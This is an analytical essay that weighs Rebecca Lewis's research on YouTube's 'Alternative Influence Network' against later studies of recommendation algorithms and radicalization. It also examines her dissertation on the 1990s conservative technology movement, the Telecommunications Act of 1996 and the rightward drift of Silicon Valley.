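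Browsing records are better evidence than comments because most viewers never comment. *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2021) used records from a representative panel of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. Far-right viewers were a small and stable share of the people who watched news on the site. "Anti-woke" channels, a category similar to the milder end of Lewis's network, grew steadily. Their viewers also tended to visit far-right websites, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no clear evidence that the channels had led them there. This is the most direct evidence against Lewis's pathway being common enough to show up in a national panel.

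Chen, Nyhan and colleagues combined browsing data with a survey in *Exposure to Alternative & Extremist Content on YouTube* to compare what people watched with what they thought. Nyhan (2021) explains in *New ADL report on extremist content exposure* that they recorded both the videos participants watched and the ones YouTube recommended. In the final version, a 2023 article in *Science Advances* based on 1,181 Americans, about 6% had watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for about 80% of the time spent on such channels. The heavy viewers had usually scored high on racial and gender resentment before recording began. Many subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw these channels recommended and rarely clicked when they did.

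The survey suggests that by 2020 YouTube was mainly serving people who already held resentful views, though some of those subscribers may have picked up their resentment on the site years before.

### Would a different algorithm solve the problem?

When the report appeared, most public criticism of YouTube concerned the algorithm that recommends what to watch next. The technology scholar Zeynep Tufekci had called the site "the Great Radicalizer" that March. Press coverage connected Lewis's report to this criticism. CJR's *YouTube’s secret life as an engine for right-wing radicalization* (2018) described the report and then said that the recommendation algorithm made the problem worse.

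Lewis agreed that recommendations could push people toward extreme videos, but she thought critics were treating a social problem as a technical one. Even if YouTube removed the algorithm, she wrote, the AIN "would still provide a pathway for radicalization," because viewers would still meet extremists as guests on shows they trusted. She and a co-author repeated the point in an NBC News essay that October. Counter Extremism Project's *YouTube's Algorithms Are Radicalizing Youth Faster Than Ever* quotes their argument that collaborations, like recommendations, can expose viewers to steadily more extreme content.

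YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and recommendations of conspiratorial and false videos declined, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A Platform ‘Weaponized’* (2022). Extremist videos remained available to people who searched for them. From May to July 2019, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a user who clicked on recommendations at random. When the user started from an alt-lite channel, five clicks on recommended channels led to an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. Five clicks on recommended videos did so about once in 2,000. The simulated user was not logged in, so these figures leave out the effect of viewing history.

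Later studies tried to include personalized recommendations. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes an experiment in which 527 users followed recommendations from their own accounts. Few ended up at extremist material, though the suggestions grew slightly narrower and leaned slightly to the right. Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts and found that channels they classed as problematic made up at most 2.5% of recommendations, but more than a third of the accounts encountered at least one. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) compared bots that copied real people's viewing with bots that followed only the recommendations, and found that the recommendations led to less partisan viewing, especially for the most partisan users.

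In the most relevant recent experiment, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. They measured people's beliefs as well as their viewing, and found that the slant had little detectable effect on policy views. The experiment could not measure any effect of watching the same host for years.

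Some extremists do blame YouTube's algorithm. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026), James Owens, an activist in the British white nationalist group Patriotic Alternative, says that YouTube served him a six-hour pro-Hitler film while he was doing his washing. The group's founder, Mark Collett, was on Lewis's 2018 graph. Owens may be right about his own case, since even a rare path could produce many activists among hundreds of millions of users. But his account cannot show how common that path was, or whether he would have found such material anyway.

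Lewis was therefore largely right about the algorithm. The studies of real users suggest that after 2019 it was not the main route to extremist channels, and the importance of subscriptions and outside links fits her view that people follow personalities and communities. Her argument about audiences has also found support. In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) uses fifteen years of data to argue that creators adapt to the likes, views and comments they receive, so that they and their audiences radicalize each other, much as Lewis had suggested about White.

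The evidence is weaker for her claim that the network turned mainstream viewers into extremists. If most of the extremist audience already had strong resentments, guest appearances may have helped them find new channels without changing many minds. None of these studies can settle whether that happened, because none separates the effect of a guest appearance from that of everything else a person watched. A researcher with browsing records could check whether Rubin's viewers began watching Molyneux after the November 2017 interview, and compare them with similar people who missed it.

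The remedy also depends on why people make the videos. Munger, in *Social Data Research Fellowship*, points out that removing advertising should work on people who make extremist videos for money, while stopping committed ideologues would mean demoting or banning them. Both motives were present in Lewis's network, often in the same person, and YouTube could not distinguish them just by reviewing a channel's guests, as she proposed.

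## What does Lewis argue about the right in Silicon Valley, and how strong is the case?

Lewis's dissertation is about a loose group of conservative writers, publishers and politicians who took up computers and the internet in the 1980s and 1990s because they hoped the technology would restore an older social order. She argues that they taught Americans to admire technology entrepreneurs and helped shape the law under which the commercial internet grew.

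The dissertation was under embargo in November 2024, when Lewis discussed it on Tech Won't Save Us with the host, Paris Marx, who had read it. She also wrote an essay on the subject for The Guardian in January 2025. The podcast explains the argument in detail, but an interview is a poor basis for judging a work of history. Lewis was summarizing from memory, without the letters, bills and magazine issues a dissertation would cite, so some of her claims may have better support than she gave on the air.

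### George Gilder and the entrepreneur

George Gilder, the central figure, was a protégé of the conservative editor William F. Buckley. In his anti-feminist 1970s book *Sexual Suicide*, he claimed that humanity would eventually stop reproducing because it no longer gave priority to having children within marriage. According to Lewis, he was preoccupied with the decline of the male breadwinner, which he blamed on women's employment, the birth control pill, no-fault divorce and the welfare state. He also claimed that welfare caused black poverty, because payments to mothers left fathers with no role.

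By the end of the decade Gilder had married and was going to church again, and his books became optimistic. He now saw entrepreneurs as the answer, reasoning that if enough men started businesses, families would not need welfare and women could return to the home. The idea also suited a time when factory jobs were disappearing and men needed another way to earn a living. Gilder became a leading promoter of supply-side economics, the theory that lower taxes on work and investment make the economy grow. In the 1990s he turned to microchips and computer networks. Readers of his newsletter bought the stocks he recommended so eagerly that prices jumped, which people called the "Gilder Effect."

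Lewis sees "a cohesive ideology" in Gilder's changes of subject, which could otherwise look like opportunism. His books support her view, since the entrepreneur who was to rescue the family in his economic books is also the hero of his technology writing. But his readers may not have accepted all of his ideas. An investor could follow Gilder's stock tips without caring whether women worked. Lewis's evidence about his fame shows how many people he reached, but not how many he persuaded, and her YouTube research has the same gap.

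### The magazines and the think tank

Two magazines carried Gilder's ideas to people in business. Steve Forbes, who took over his family's company in 1990 and ran for president in 1996 on a flat tax, started the supplement *Forbes ASAP*. It went to about 800,000 *Forbes* subscribers roughly every two months, and almost every issue had a long essay by Gilder. Young conservatives in Silicon Valley who also admired Buckley founded *Upside*, which covered entrepreneurs and put Gilder on its cover several times.

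Gilder's interest in networks was partly political. He thought the news media were liberal and the public schools too secular, and he expected the internet to weaken both. Newt Gingrich, the Republican who became Speaker of the House in 1995, had similar hopes. He was a lifelong technology enthusiast who had written about moon colonies. Lewis says Gingrich also wanted the internet to help people bypass doctors, whom he considered too sympathetic to AIDS patients. In the early 1990s, organizations in this network began putting their own publications and libraries online.

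Lewis connects this effort to the YouTube channels she had studied earlier. Dennis Prager, whose PragerU makes videos attacking what schools teach, was influenced by Gilder and worked with some of the organizations that went online early. Prager's career links the two periods, but one example doesn't show that the other YouTubers inherited anything from Gilder.

The group's main policy organization was the Progress and Freedom Foundation (PFF), a think tank tied to Gilder and Gingrich. Its founders drew inspiration from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group with roots in the 1960s counterculture. The two organizations became allies. Lewis says a journalist of the time called them "bedfellows of unimaginable strangeness."

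The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Progress and Freedom Foundation (PFF) both wanted the government to leave the internet alone, but for opposite reasons. People at the EFF hoped for communities without hierarchy and thought officials would spoil them. The PFF's circle believed that government imposed an artificial hierarchy and that natural ones would emerge once it withdrew. Marx quoted a line from Lewis's dissertation in which John Perry Barlow, an EFF founder, says that Gingrich's culture is at war with his own but that the two men have no disagreements about the net.

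Lewis suspects that the two sides were closer than Barlow admitted. He was a Republican and former cattle rancher, and his image of the internet as a frontier appealed to the same ideal of rugged manhood. She says she is not an expert on the EFF and relies on other scholars for that part of her account.

### The "public lane"

The coalition's main opponent was Vice President Al Gore. His term "information superhighway" deliberately referred to the interstate highways, which his father had worked on in Congress. Gore first imagined the government building the networks as a public works project and using them to extend the reach of schools and libraries. Public-interest groups wanted part of the system kept free of commerce, as a "public lane" for education and civic discussion. Drawing on the communication scholar Patricia Aufderheide, Lewis says one draft bill would have set aside about 20%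 of the internet for this purpose.

The plan failed. Lewis says this was because, after Republicans won the House in 1994, Gingrich and his allies could rewrite the legislation and press other members to support it. But she also says Gore "pretty quickly started caving" to corporate interests. If so, the public plan was already in trouble before Gingrich became Speaker. President Clinton signed the final law, and most Democrats in Congress voted for it, so both parties helped defeat the public lane.

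### Did the 1996 Act do what Lewis says?

Lewis calls the Telecommunications Act of 1996 "a massively deregulatory bill," and the conference report that Congress approved similarly describes its purpose as a "pro-competitive, de-regulatory national policy framework." The law removed many limits on what companies could own and which markets they could enter. But it also created new regulation, requiring established local phone monopolies to connect competitors to their networks and to rent them individual parts of those networks on reasonable terms.

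Her most specific claim is wrong in several ways. She says Fox News was "a direct result" of the Act, because Rupert Murdoch could now own both newspapers and television.

The rule Lewis seems to have in mind dated from 1975 and barred a company from owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same market. Murdoch had already obtained an exemption in New York, where the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted 2 to 1 in June 1993 to let him buy back the *New York Post* while keeping his television station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Murdoch Gets New Shot at New York Post* (1993). The Act did not repeal the rule either. Murdoch's company was still asking for a permanent waiver in 2020, and the FCC (2021) told Senator Cory Booker that its staff had refused and granted a temporary one instead.

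In any case, the rule covered broadcast stations, and Fox News was primarily a cable channel. Murdoch announced it in January 1996, shortly before the Act became law on February 8. He needed room on crowded cable systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Murdoch Will Launch 24-Hour News Channel* reported his hint that cable operators who refused the channel might lose Fox's football games. *Fox News takes on CNN* (Young, 1996) reported that the channel opened that October.

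The history of Fox News does fit Lewis's larger argument about conservatives building their own media. Murdoch had said that a more conservative channel was needed to counter a "liberal" CNN. In other parts of the industry, the Act's ownership provisions did much of what she describes, and radio would have been a much better example than Fox News. The Act abolished the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own, according to the University of Oregon's *1996 Telecommunications Act*. Congress also told the FCC to be more willing to waive its limits on owning radio and television stations together in the 50 largest markets.

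Lewis is closer to the truth when she says the PFF and the EFF helped remove most of the "affirmative" public-interest provisions, such as the public lane. But this claim needs qualifying, because section 254 of the Act wrote universal service into law and requires phone companies to serve schools and libraries at a discount. The FCC used it to create the E-Rate program, which has subsidized internet connections for schools and libraries since the late 1990s. Lewis mentions that Gore boasted about the universal service language but treats it as a minor exception.

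The discounts for schools and libraries are a substantial gain, since many advocates of the public lane cared most about those institutions. But the discounts pay for a connection to the network and do not reserve any space on it. A child in a subsidized library can get online but will then find mostly commercial services. Advocates got much of the access they wanted, but they did not get their way on who would run the services people used once connected.

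Section 230 is in the same law, in a part titled "Online family empowerment." The section's heading refers to "private blocking and screening of offensive material." Those words support Lewis's view that the section was about more than free speech. Congress was encouraging companies to remove offensive posts themselves by promising that courts would not treat the companies as the publisher of whatever remained.

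Lewis adds that Section 230 enabled "our public spheres to be commercial entities first and foremost." The law did make large commercial platforms less risky to run, but its protection does not depend on making a profit, and it expressly covers services offered by libraries and educational institutions. A public lane could also have operated under Section 230, but it lacked money and reserved capacity.

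### Ideas or lobbying?

The hardest question for the dissertation is whether Gilder and Gingrich's ideas changed the outcome. Telecommunications companies wanted deregulation for their own reasons, and they funded some of the think tanks Lewis studies. She calls their lobbying "a massive, massive force." If the companies would have won deregulation anyway, the PFF gave them good arguments but didn't change the result.

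A historian could try to separate the influence of the ideas from that of the money by looking for issues on which the ideas had an effect the money could not have had. Lewis's account of the fight over online pornography is the most promising example. She adds a third position to the usual version, in which Christian conservatives wanted the government to censor the internet and libertarians defended free speech. Gilder's allies called themselves "anti-statist moralists," as opposed to the "statist moralists" who wanted a ban. They thought that a few television networks had corrupted the culture, and that morality would return once anyone could become a producer. Gilder predicted that pornography would be only a tiny part of the internet.

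Lewis says this group gradually brought the other moralists around. If so, that was an achievement of persuasion, because phone companies had no comparable moral case to offer religious voters. But the change came too late to explain the 1996 Act, which includes criminal penalties for obscene and indecent material online. Supporters of government control still had the votes that February, though the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions the next year.

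Another test would be to compare the PFF's papers with successive drafts of the bill and with what companies were requesting at the time. If a provision appeared first in the PFF's proposals, and no major company had asked for it, the case that the PFF influenced the bill would be strong. On the podcast, Lewis credited the PFF and the EFF with helping to establish Section 230, but she did not describe what either group did to get it passed. Her evidence therefore shows that the PFF belonged to the winning coalition, but not how much the coalition needed it.

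Some of Lewis's claims about the present are even less well supported. She said that Elon Musk's control of Twitter was "in many ways" a direct result of the 1990s. But the 1996 Act repealed no rule that would have stopped Musk from buying a website such as Twitter, though Gilder would presumably have approved of an entrepreneur running a major medium as he liked.

### Hippies, founders and billionaires

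The best-known history of Silicon Valley's politics, *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* by the Stanford communication professor Fred Turner, starts instead with hippies and hackers. They came together between the 1960s and the 1990s, as Turner discusses in jasmi.news' *from counterculture to cyberculture*. In his account, people who had lost faith in government and conventional politics came to see computers as tools for building better communities, and their distrust of the state then made them useful partners for business.

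Turner and Lewis mostly complement each other but differ in emphasis. She uses his work to explain the EFF's side of the alliance, and his book also covers Gingrich and Gilder. Turner explains why people with egalitarian hopes ended up supporting deregulation, while Lewis studies people who never had such hopes and saw inequality as natural. Her contribution is to show that these people had their own program, including views on women and the family, and were not just taking advantage of the hippies' naivety.

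Lewis gives several reasons why the group is less well remembered. Gilder lost his reputation in the dot-com crash, which he had not publicly predicted, and most of the magazines closed. Silicon Valley then changed its image. She also blames the common belief that reactionaries distrust new technology. As a counterexample, she cites the Italian futurists, artists linked to early fascism who worshipped fast cars and rejected women's place in public life. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who Lewis says worked closely with Gilder in the late 1990s, has named the futurist leader Filippo Tommaso Marinetti as a patron saint of "techno-optimism."

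The comparison shows that modern technology and reactionary politics can go together. It does not show that Gilder is a fascist, and Lewis conceded that it might seem "a big leap." Others now use the word "fascism" more freely. Gil Durán's bestseller *The Nerd Reich*, which Marwick helped discuss at a New York event in September 2026, has "Silicon Valley Fascism" in its subtitle (Hendrix, 2026, *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*).

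Research on what technology founders believed poses a more serious challenge. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, drew on four original surveys, including one of technology entrepreneurs. They began that survey in February 2017 and found respondents through Crunchbase, a database of companies, according to Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business's summary of the results, wealthy founders were more liberal than all but the most committed progressives on trade, taxes and social issues, but more conservative than most Republicans on regulation.

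The founders shared Gilder's dislike of regulation but rejected most of his other views, including his conservatism about the family and taxes, which suggests that his ideology did not spread through the industry as a whole. Lewis can fairly reply that she is describing an influential "strain" in Silicon Valley and has never said that most founders belonged to it, but this limits her claim. The survey is consistent with the view that Gilder's circle helped make deregulation respectable, and equally with the simpler view that business owners dislike being regulated. It also counts founders equally, so it cannot show what a few billionaires with far more money and power were thinking.

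Some writers on the left focus on those billionaires. Verso's *Class Struggle and the New Tech Right* describes technology capitalists who until recently seemed committed to the center-left, then broke with the Democrats and presented their exit as a heroic stand against "woke" rule. It treats the change as recent and explains it by class, whereas Lewis sees an old tradition becoming visible. Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Farther and Farther Right* argues that the shift now extends beyond chief executives, and opens at a San Francisco literary happy hour where left-liberals mix with nationalists. A single event is weak evidence about a whole industry, though surveys from 2017 can't establish what has happened since.

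### From Obama to Trump, and AI

Lewis argues that the technology industry looked liberal for so long, despite this history, because people mistook its convenient relationship with the Obama administration for left-wing conviction. She told Democracy Now!'s *Tech’s Rightward Drift* in January 2025, two days after Trump's second inauguration, that the Obama administration had welcomed technology companies and let them do what they wanted. When the Biden administration pursued the companies over monopoly and regulation, she said, many of their leaders turned to Trump in the hope of deregulation.

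This fits the survey well, since founders who were liberal on everything except regulation had little reason to leave the Democrats until Democrats began to regulate them. It fits less well with Lewis's emphasis on ideology. If the companies backed whoever left them alone, their interests explain most of the change, and the reactionary tradition explains only why some leaders were so enthusiastic about Trump and why they already had a language of heroic founders. Fear of regulation alone also doesn't explain why executives trusted Trump, since the federal antitrust cases against Google and Facebook began in 2020, during his first term. Lewis partly allows for this by saying that "mutual fear" drove the relationship along with shared interests. Trump had power over regulation, while the executives could make him look like a leader of the future.

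In the same interview, Lewis discussed Trump's recent announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion joint venture by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build AI infrastructure, and his move to rescind Biden's executive order on AI. She called this a sign that the administration would "do everything to help out the tech titans" promoting the technology, and thought it showed their closeness more clearly than the executives' front-row seats at the inauguration. She also noted the involvement of Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison, whom she described as a longtime Trump loyalist and one of the biggest right-wing forces in Silicon Valley since the 1980s. Ellison fits her argument about continuity better than most of the executives at the inauguration, because his politics did not change when Biden's regulators took office.
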